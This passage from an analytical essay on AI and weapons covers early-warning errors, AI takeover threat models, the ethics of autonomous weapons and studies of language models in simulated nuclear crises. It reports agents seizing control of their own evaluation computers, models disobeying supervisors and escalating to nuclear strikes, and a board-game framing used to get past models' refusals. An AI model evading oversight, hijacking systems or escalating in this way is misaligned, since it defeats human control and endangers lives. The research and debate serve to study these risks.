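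If a sensor never misses a real attack, the chance that an alarm is real is roughly *a* ÷ (*a* + *f*), where *a* is the chance of an attack on any given day and *f* is the chance of a false alarm. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | Chance of an attack that day | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period, one sensor | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
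| Quiet period, two independent sensors agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 99% |
| Severe crisis, one sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

Even if a sensor gives a false alarm only once in 27 years, almost all its alarms in a quiet period will be false, because real attacks are much rarer still. An alarm from two sensors is far more reliable, provided that they fail for different reasons. This is why the American early-warning system looks for confirmation from both satellites and radar. AI could add another independent check, and Scharre suggests comparing two algorithms trained on different data. But if one program interprets both the satellite and the radar signals, a single fault could produce both alarms, and officers would mistake them for independent confirmation.

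AI could also distort a government's estimate of how likely an attack is. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks and the movements of senior leaders. KGB officers earned credit for sending reports, so they sent many, and much of the data was worthless. A system like that can lead a government to believe it is in a severe crisis when it is not, and then a single false alarm looks convincing.

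Rodriguez made the fair objection to Scharre that modern language models can draw on a lot of information about nuclear strategy, and that one might well have flagged a five-missile attack as implausible. Scharre agreed, but asked how reliably a model would do so. There are no examples of a nuclear surprise attack to train a model on or test it against. Researchers have run models through simulated crises, but a simulation can't show how often a model would be right about a real crisis. A model's explanation of its verdict also may not reflect how it reached that verdict.

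Over-trust makes the risk worse. According to Schneider's summary, Horowitz thinks the real danger in military AI is generals who trust their dashboards too much. Petrov doubted his system partly because it was new. An officer whose system has been right every day for ten years has much less reason to doubt it, so a more reliable system may leave people less prepared for a rare, serious error.

The case in favor starts with what Scharre calls the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never otherwise, but many safeguards against an unauthorized launch also make an authorized one harder. AI might help meet both requirements at once. A state with better warning has less reason to launch in haste, and its rivals have less reason to try a surprise attack if they know it would be detected. Scharre also proposes training a system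 to look for reasons an alarm might be false, a modest use that seems clearly sensible. It might check whether somebody has loaded a training tape or whether a scientific rocket has gone up. This bias toward doubt could delay the response to a genuine attack, but a state whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait.

Scharre praises the use of AI to find mobile missile launchers in images, but better surveillance could also make the launchers' owner fear losing them all in a first strike, as with missile submarines. Scharre thinks such a strike is extremely unlikely to work. For example, if a state has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is about 0.6%, and on average five would survive. But a government that feels exposed may still build more missiles or plan to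 fire them sooner, and Scharre believes that American advances in surveillance partly explain China's nuclear build-up.

Conventional weapons can have this effect too. A volume from the Stockholm peace research institute, SIPRI (2019), treats conventional uses of AI as a possible cause of nuclear escalation, and Altmann and Sauer note that small autonomous weapons could attack the antennas and sensors of a nuclear force. Scharre says he doesn't know whether AI will make nuclear deterrence more or less stable overall. His uncertainty seems right, because the effect depends on which jobs governments give AI. Using it to judge whether an attack has begun is much riskier than using it to look for reasons to doubt that one has. For systems close to nuclear weapons, the Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with AI in practice.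 These measures would at least show which of these jobs the software was doing.

### An AI system with aims of its own

In the remaining argument, the AI itself is the enemy. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made modern chatbots possible and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His lecture appears in full in Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the American military. He thinks many people could die, but he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody did, so a permanent one would still be an existential catastrophe.

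He said that any estimate would be a subjective opinion. His best-known figure, "something like a coin flip", applies only if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, which he hopes they won't do. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

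These estimates concern AI in general, not weapons. Wiblin's summary of the second lecture does list drones, robots and new weapons, along with hacking and persuasion, among the advantages that AI systems would have over humanity. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) also reports his warning that AI could create novel weapons and commandeer robots. In both accounts, weapons are things a hostile AI might invent or seize, and neither account reports him tracing the risk to the autonomous weapons that armed forces are buying now.

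For an AI system to take over by turning existing weapons on people, at least four things would have to be true:

- It has aims that conflict with human control, and it acts on them.
- It can carry out a long plan without its developers or users noticing in time.
- It gains command of enough weapons, and of the fuel, ammunition and repairs that keep them working.
- People cannot disconnect the weapons or defeat them.

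There is now some evidence on the first two conditions. Christiano argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took control of the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks this followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim for a complete takeover. Those differences are large, but the episode makes it hard to dismiss the first two conditions as science fiction. It provides very little evidence about the other two, because the agents took control of computers, not weapons.

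Armed forces run by AI would make the third condition easier to meet. At present, a hacker who got into an army's network could do great damage but could not make its soldiers fight for him. If software flew the aircraft and drove the tanks, whoever controlled the software would have an army. Scharre accepts that automation increases this risk but questions by how much. He thinks a takeover by force would probably require armed forces much more automated than today's and a society more dependent on digital networks, and he sees society becoming more dependent on them. He worries more about AI systems that gain power through companies or by controlling what people read and see.

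Civilian robots may matter too. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed security flaws in robots made by the Chinese firm Unitree. He warned that a superintelligent system could take over all of the robots at once and use them for surveillance and coordinated operations. Their shared software matters more than their number, because a single flaw can expose every machine. But people still have to charge and repair the robots, most of which carry no weapons.

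A capable AI might not need anyone to give it weapons, however. The researcher Carl Shulman, whom Patel interviewed in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, described how a group of AI systems could threaten to release biological weapons, seize infrastructure through cyberattacks, build armies of machines and offer technology to countries that cooperated. Those countries would then supply the repairs and ammunition the AI systems needed. Shulman also accepts that people who call a takeover likely should be able to describe concrete ways it could happen. That is a good answer to Scharre's complaint that in many such scenarios the AI becomes superintelligent and then "magic happens", as if factories and distances no longer mattered.

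If Shulman is right, automated armed forces matter most for AI systems of middling ability, which could hijack an army but couldn't build one. A much more capable system would have other ways to take over, and a much weaker one couldn't carry out the hijacking. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore offer only limited protection against a takeover. The risk of takeover is a better reason to secure the software of military machines, and to avoid connecting them all to one network, than to ban them.

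Some sceptics doubt that weapons belong in this discussion. *Weaponized AI Narratives* (August 2026) compares the dangers in science fiction about armed AI with the technical features of known autonomous and partly autonomous weapons. It finds serious military, legal and ethical risks, but concludes that technical limits keep present weapons from being an independent existential threat. That conclusion is well supported, because these weapons can't plan a campaign or supply themselves, but it covers only weapons acting alone. In Christiano's scenario, the threat comes from an AI system that nobody built as a weapon. According to the study, the danger could also grow if weapons gained strategic autonomy, networks that let them operate in large numbers, and more independence from human oversight. Strategic autonomy and independence from oversight are close to the first two conditions above.

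Other doubts are about the people giving the warning. Infobae reports that the news site Gizmodo said some AI safety organizations raise money and benefit from urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop there. Scharre says his colleagues in national security plan carefully for a war with China that has never happened, but accuse anyone who describes an escaped AI of having watched too many films. He remembers hearing the same about drone swarms 15 years ago. His experience is a reason not to dismiss the takeover argument for sounding like a film, though it doesn't show that the argument is right, since many ideas that sound like films never come true.

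Circuit breakers would be much less useful here than against a flash war, because a capable AI with aims of its own might try to remove the limits on its behavior, which a drone that misreads a sunset would not do. BetaKit reports Christiano's warning that it could be hard to get people to agree to shut such systems down, especially if the AI disrupted their attempts to coordinate. Limits that don't depend on software, such as requiring a person to refuel and rearm weapons by hand, would be harder for an AI to get around.

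## The argument that machines should not decide who is killed

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills one enemy soldier who is a lawful target. It harms nobody else, and the war doesn't spread. Russell and Christiano would have little to object to. Someone who accepts the dignity framing would still say the soldier was wronged, because no human decided that he should die.

"Humanity" in this argument means a standard of conduct, not the species. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, wrote in a 2013 report that taking humans out of the loop risks taking humanity out of it too. The word has the same sense in the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision of the laws of war. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that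 fully autonomous weapons would probably violate the clause. Lawyers disagree about whether such a general clause can outlaw a weapon by itself, but its mention of public conscience helps explain why campaigners cite opinion surveys.

### A decision that nobody makes

Heyns asked whether letting robots decide whom to kill was inherently wrong, even if they could obey the laws of war and saved lives on average. If it was, no other consideration could justify it. He reasoned that a human being has to make the decision to kill and bear the moral burden of it. A machine has no morality and cannot die, so in his view it cannot understand what it means to take a life. He noted that people let machines judge whether a ball is out but not whether a defendant is guilty.

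Heyns drew on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued in 2012 that the laws of war implicitly require a human decision to use lethal force. Without one, Asaro says, a killing is arbitrary, and human rights law forbids arbitrary killing. Asaro calls a killing arbitrary if nobody has weighed the reasons for and against killing that particular person, even if a machine applies the same rule to everybody. His argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that every killing in war needs such weighing, and Heyns himself gave some weight to people's intuitive reactions.

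### Who answers for the death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its software may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow asked whom they should charge when no pilot made the decision.

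The programmers may have warned the buyer of the risk, and the more a system learns for itself, the less they could have foreseen its actions. The commander ordered the flight but didn't control the choice of target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compared such machines to child soldiers, who can choose whom to shoot but are too young to answer for it. An army could always blame the commander, but Sparrow thought that would be unfair, and that blaming nobody would treat the dead like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

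Several writers think that someone can be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already determines how responsibility is shared. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that an officer could accept responsibility in advance in return for a prestigious post. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that it is incoherent to suppose a machine could make genuine decisions but bear no responsibility for them.

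Signing in advance makes it easy to find someone to punish, but it doesn't make that person guilty of a choice he neither made nor foresaw. Heyns saw a similar difficulty in existing law, which normally holds commanders responsible for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known it was coming. Few commanders would understand a machine's programming well enough to foresee what it would do.

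A better answer is that an officer who can't predict what a weapon will do is at fault for releasing it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) compares using such a weapon to firing blind. It states that a human always decides to launch, and must first check that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. If officers followed that rule, Sparrow's gap would largely close. His argument would then be a good reason to forbid unpredictable weapons, but not predictable ones. He accepted this for the autonomous weapons of 2007, which he compared to long-range artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that go astray.

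### People as data

Stop Killer Robots calls another part of the wrong "digital dehumanisation", and its *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* gives this as a reason for banning systems that target people. In *Banning killer robots*, Symons quotes Docherty's complaint that the algorithms in such weapons turn people, soldiers as much as civilians, into numerical values and then into objects.

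But war already treats people as members of a category. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy because of his uniform, without knowing anything else about him. The usual reply is that the category has exceptions. An enemy may drop his rifle or fall wounded, and a human soldier may notice and stop. This difference matters today, but it depends on what machines can recognize. If a weapon could recognize every surrender, the only objection left would be Heyns's, that nobody had considered the man's life.

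### Mines, shells and respect

Armies have long killed people whom nobody chose individually, as when a crew shells a ridge without knowing who is on it. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow argued, following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that a combatant must attack even an enemy as a person, for reasons that apply to him, and that nobody does this when an autonomous weapon attacks. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied, in an article also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), that using accepted weapons shows no more respect than using autonomous ones. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Michael Skerker, Purves and Jenkins note that many people find death by machine grotesque, but that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a human or a machine does the killing.

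Sparrow answers that mines are wrong too. In 2007 he wrote that anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. In his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), he acknowledged that an army can fence and mark a minefield to keep civilians out. If mines are wrong even there, the danger to civilians can't be the reason. Sparrow therefore accepts that the wrong is much older than AI.

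Artillery is a harder case for this argument, because few people think that shelling an enemy position is wrong in itself. The best available distinction is that, with artillery, a person has judged that the people in a particular place may be attacked now. An autonomous weapon released for ten minutes over an enemy trench is very close to meeting that condition, while one that patrols a province for a week is much more like a mine. If there is a wrong here, it probably grows with the time and area over which the weapon can select its own victims, and no definition of autonomy will mark the point where it begins.

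Scharre's objection is blunter. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* quotes him calling the dignity complaint "almost bizarre", since no tradition gives enemies the right to a dignified death in war. The article replies that he misunderstands the complaint, which is about the respect that moral agents owe each other and does not require that a robot's victim die any more horribly than a sniper's. The correction is fair, but if the victim is no worse off, it is harder to argue that avoiding this wrong is worth extra deaths.

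### Arkin's robot soldier

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks robots could reduce the number of deaths. He starts with how badly soldiers can behave. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. A robot has no fear or anger, no dead friends to avenge and no need to protect itself. A frightened soldier may shoot at a figure in a doorway, but a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon.

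Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the robot's planning software and its gun. In outline, it works like this:

1. The planning software proposes an attack.
2. The governor blocks the attack if it would break any rule taken from the laws of war.
3. It also blocks the attack unless the robot's orders positively call for it, so the default is to hold fire.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians, looks for a weapon or position that would reduce it, and allows the shot only if the remaining harm is not excessive.

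Heyns took this case seriously and reported the view that armies might have a duty to use robots if robots obeyed the law better than soldiers, much as some human rights groups have argued for a duty to use smart bombs.

The governor can apply only the rules whose conditions the robot can recognize. A rule against shooting people who surrender is useless if the robot can't tell that they are surrendering, and there is no formula for how much civilian harm is excessive. Better software might help the robot recognize surrender. Judging whether harm is excessive is harder, because commanders have to weigh civilian lives against a military advantage that changes during the battle.

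An army could get most of what Arkin wants without letting the robot decide. A soldier who operates a weapon from far away is in no danger either, and the army could install the governor on that weapon to veto the soldier's unlawful shots. The remaining case for autonomy is that an enemy can jam the radio link, or that a human may be too slow. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that both would push armies toward full autonomy. They are serious military reasons, but they have little to do with whether machines behave better than soldiers.

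Freedom from anger may not be much of a safeguard, either. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanize the people who use them as well as their victims, because killing becomes an authorized routine and moral restraint wears away. Heyns argued that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, while a robot built to the legal minimum never would. Arkin's supporters could answer that engineers can program a robot to be more merciful than the law requires, though an army at war seems to have little reason to want that.

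The ICRC (2026) points out that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. This is good evidence that precise weapons don't make an army restrained. It doesn't test Arkin's proposal, though, because people still decided how much harm to accept in those wars.

### Who holds the position in 2026

*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* advised campaigners to lead with this argument, and several of the best-known opponents of these weapons now do. Guterres wants to ban all autonomous weapons that operate without human control and has called them "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", according to CUAS Hub's *UN leader calls for ban on lethal autonomous weapons*.

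Pope Leo XIV addressed the subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), a letter of high authority in the Catholic Church. The Vatican's notice of its release on May 25, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), describes its subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes a passage in which Leo wrote that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", and that the decision must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". This rule concerns how people decide to use lethal force, and it applies regardless of how many people the weapon would kill.

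The ICRC's position is narrower. Laurent Gisel, who heads its arms unit, told reporters in August 2026 that it was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026). It proposes two prohibitions:

- *Unpredictable autonomous weapons*, whose workings and effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Likely examples are weapons that go on learning after launch and some kinds of swarm.
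- *Anti-personnel autonomous weapons*, which their makers design, or their users employ, to target people directly.

The ICRC's draft treaty wording for the second ban covers any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits on time, area and number of attacks, and only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus would not qualify, because it may carry troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon.

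The ICRC's reasons are largely legal. It doubts that autonomous weapons that target people could be used in realistic combat without seriously endangering civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also calls such weapons ethically unacceptable, but treats the ethical argument as outside the scope of its position paper.

The ICRC's joint appeal with Guterres warns that the world is close to crossing a moral red line, and Gisel told the same briefing that there was no confirmed evidence of fully autonomous weapons being used to target people (UN, 2026). Yet the ICRC's paper calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. On that view, armies crossed the line long ago, and most states later stepped back by banning anti-personnel mines. This history helps the ICRC's case by showing that states can forbid machines that target people while keeping those that target vehicles.

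The distinction fits some parts of the dignity argument better than others. An autonomous weapon that destroys a tank also kills the crew, and nobody has decided that those particular soldiers should die. Heyns's objection seems to cover them, since he asked whether such weapons were acceptable against anyone, including enemy fighters. The complaint about data doesn't apply to them, because the weapon's sensors detect the tank and don't classify the people in it.

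### If the weapons were safe and accurate

Suppose soldiers would kill 20 civilians in taking a town and autonomous weapons would kill ten. If the dignity argument is an absolute rule, as Heyns suggests it would be, the army must send the soldiers, and ten more people will die so that a human makes each decision. It is hard to tell the families of those ten that this choice honored human dignity. Jenkins and Purves argue that respect for people instead favors the weapon that kills fewer civilians.

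A more modest version treats killing without a human decision as a wrong that other reasons can outweigh. It would support a ban if the machines were only slightly safer than soldiers, but not if they were much safer. It already supports the ICRC's narrower prohibition, because nobody has shown that weapons that target people are any safer. Of the arguments in this section, only the absolute version would justify a permanent ban on weapons proven safe and accurate, and few people who think about the ten civilians will be comfortable with that version.

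AI targeting support is a harder case for governments than for philosophers. The ICRC's paper does not cover it, and a ban on autonomous weapons would normally leave it legal. But if the wrong is that nobody considers whether a person should die, an officer's signature matters only as evidence that somebody considered it. Sparrow noted in 2007 that the problem he raised also arises when a pilot makes the final decision but relies on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. Leo's phrase about opaque processes seems to apply here too.

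The practical test is whether the officer could have refused a target for a reason the software didn't supply. To do that, the officer needs time, something to check the list against, and commanders who don't punish refusals. An army could help by limiting how many targets one officer may approve in a day, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not require.

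## Experiments with AI models: simulated crises and help with biological and chemical weapons

Experiments can help test two claims about AI and weapons, though they can't settle whether it is wrong for a machine to decide who dies. Researchers can put a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, in charge of an imaginary state and see whether it starts a nuclear war. They can also give beginners a hard biology task, let half of them use AI, and compare the results. People on several sides of the debate draw stronger conclusions from both kinds of experiment than the results support.

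### The first crisis games

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, that later researchers have copied or criticized. They invented eight nations, some with conflicting aims, and had a single model play all eight for 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from disarmament to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a quiet one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran ten games for each combination, 150 in all. In the prompt, they told the models that actions had real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

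GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions in the quiet scenario, which, with eight nations acting for two weeks, comes to slightly more than one nuclear strike per game on average. GPT-4-Base used them most, in about 7% of its actions, or some 20 times per game. This version of GPT-4 lacks the later training in which people rate a model's answers to make it more helpful and less harmful. It gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for one attack.

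Rivera and colleagues called their results an illustrative proof of concept. In their brief for policymakers, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), they reported that all the models showed forms of escalation. That is true on their scale, which counts a great deal as escalation. Posturing adds four points and a peaceful gesture subtracts only two, so a nation that builds up its army and opens peace talks on the same day scores as escalating. Two of the five models never launched a nuclear weapon, which a legislator might not guess after reading that every model escalated.

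The games also had no human players to compare the models with. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise an American president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Then they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate such teams, with 80 games for each set-up. Of the 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less.

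Not all the differences pointed toward war. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon pick targets. More troubling, the models' choices did not differ significantly when the researchers described the players as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths, and the simulated debates had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". When the researchers added the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often. This may be because the first priority was to protect American lives, but a model that interprets orders this way would need supervision if used as an adviser.

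### Nuclear weapons in 95% of games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the crisis, predicted the rival's next move and announced an intention. Each then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. In 95% of the games, the best-known figure in this field, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which strike military targets rather than cities. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the options, even when it was losing.

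The number spread under headlines such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and happened three times. Two of those cases occurred because Payne's program imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more drastic one. It turned a final warning and a round of tactical strikes by GPT-5.2 into attacks on the enemy's population. In the third case, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

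The rules probably explain much of the rest. Each turn, the side that took the more drastic action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory automatically, so it isn't very surprising that no model made one. Threats to destroy cities gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. Civilian deaths didn't affect the score. The briefings also encouraged escalation. In a scenario about an imminent enemy attack, the prompt included the words "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Human players who wanted to win might also have learned to escalate, but Payne had none, so nobody knows whether people would have done better.

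The largest difference in the tournament was between games with and without a deadline. GPT-5.2 used a tactical nuclear weapon in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. These results support Payne's conclusion that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. They don't show that the deadline caused the change because, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and in several of them the state faced destruction.

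### How the question changes the answer

In two experiments published in August 2026, a model makes a single decision instead of playing out a crisis, which lets researchers change one thing at a time. One is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), who work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. They wrote 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advises a real nuclear-armed state and has five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

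This result and Payne's can both be right because they count different things. Jensen and colleagues count individual answers, while Payne counts games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. If every decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98^31, or about 47%. The length of the games could account for about half of Payne's 95%. His rules and more desperate scenarios are the most likely explanation for the rest.

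*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a state in the last round of a board game. The state has nuclear weapons, its rival has none and can't retaliate, and a launch wins at once. Touchent ran every combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. Five models launched in most runs whatever the language. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when its side was already winning easily, launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer when asked outright about launching a nuclear strike. The results therefore describe how these models behave once someone has got around their initial refusal.

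Prompts can also make a model less likely to escalate. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the quiet scenario of Rivera and colleagues with one small model from the French company Mistral. In one version, they added fewer than 50 words telling the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting. The table compares the effects of several such changes.

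| What changed | Experiment | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline games instead of open-ended ones | Payne, GPT-5.2 | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Advice to North Korea instead of the United States | Jensen and colleagues, eight models | Answers choosing nuclear threat or use | 10% | 31% |
| Instruction to reason in English, instead of no instruction | Touchent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Launches when already winning | 40% | 93% |
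| Instruction to reason in Japanese instead of English | Touchent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Launches when already winning | 93% | 37% |
| Request to consider de-escalation | Elbaum and Panter, Mistral 7B | Average escalation score | 6.4 | 2.8 |

The third row raises the most concern about using such a model as an adviser. Both prompts were in English, and the second only added a sentence telling the model to think in English, yet launches more than doubled. A staff officer could add such a sentence without suspecting that it would affect the model's decisions.

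Touchent suggests that Japanese brings with it a vocabulary of nuclear suffering. In Japanese, Sonnet wrote of the "moral cost" of a launch, an idea that was not in the prompt. In English too, Sonnet launched less often when it used moral language, in 1 of 13 runs compared with 11 of the 17 runs without it. Touchent's explanation is plausible, but a model produces its reasons and its choice together, so the moral language may accompany restraint without causing it.

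Models can give different answers when the same question is repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistent answers were not necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

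Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because simple instructions can control the problem. Their 50-word de-escalation prompt reduced nuclear strikes to zero, but they tested it in only ten games. Even if strikes occurred in one game in four on average, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in ten games. Prompts that short can also make models more aggressive. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for the Chinese model DeepSeek.

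Researchers disagree about why AI models escalate simulated crises. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect the training texts, since strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or live with defeat. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, suspect the way the games are designed. When they let AI players set their own aims and describe their moves freely, the players found ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the crisis turned nuclear.

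League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Both are probably partly right. Rivera's five models played by the same rules, and the share of their actions that were nuclear in the quiet scenario ranged from zero to 7%, so the model matters. The deadline games and the added goal suggest that the task matters too. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one model, varying the goal and the menu of options separately. That would cost little and do more to settle the question than another tournament between new models.

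### From a game to a command system

People usually cite these experiments to support the lost-control framing. They are weak evidence about real nuclear command, mainly because the models in the games decide whether to use nuclear weapons, a role no government has proposed for one. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use, and Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A model is more likely to summarize reports or draft options for an officer. The danger then depends on what the officer does with the model's work, and none of these experiments had a person read a model's advice and then decide.

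Limiting a model to a fixed set of answers can also make it look more hostile than it is. In the arms-control scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, models had to choose between cooperating and not cooperating, and Gemini and the Chinese model GLM refused to cooperate about 70% of the time. When the researchers later repeated a few of these questions and let the models reject both options, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers. Each time, they proposed conditional cooperation, which is an ordinary negotiating position in diplomacy.

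As with early warning, there is no real case to check the models' answers against, and experts disagree about the right move in an imagined one. League and Dawson point out that running a model a thousand times measures its tendencies precisely but doesn't show whether they are bad. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense institute RUSI, describes research that tries to be more realistic by using detailed scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, and lessons from exercises with human players. More realism would help, but there would still be no real cases to compare the results with.

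Some writers draw large conclusions from these games. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Rivera's result and a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. It argues that nobody has a method of verifying that an advanced model won't make a catastrophic military decision. That is a good argument for arms control, but it doesn't depend on any model having launched a strike in a simulation. The paper also says it would not be surprising if similar experiments with biological or chemical weapons had the same result, but the nuclear games offer no evidence for that.

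According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, fear of AI in nuclear decisions has grown strong enough to help move the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' symbolic Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026. The simulated crises can't show that AI is likely to start a nuclear war. They also can't justify the title's confident claim that it won't, because weak evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't show that it is safe. They do support the narrower rule that no one should let a language model choose among nuclear options, or rank them for a hurried commander, while its answers still change when someone repeats the question.

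### The argument about biological and chemical weapons

The other group of experiments addresses the worry that AI could help people who want to kill, a risk that doesn't depend on anyone losing control. A biological or chemical weapon takes knowledge, materials and practical skill, and few of the people who would like to commit mass murder have all three. If AI supplied the knowledge and answered questions when the work went wrong, more of them might succeed. Diseases can spread from person to person, so one successful attack could kill far more people than the attacker could reach directly, which is why writers on existential risk worry more about engineered diseases than about drones. Chemical weapons don't spread this way, so their maximum death toll is much lower. The argument resembles the mass-killing framing, except that the AI helps make the weapon instead of being part of it. The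 Future of Life Institute and the Federation of American Scientists present it as a case of convergence.

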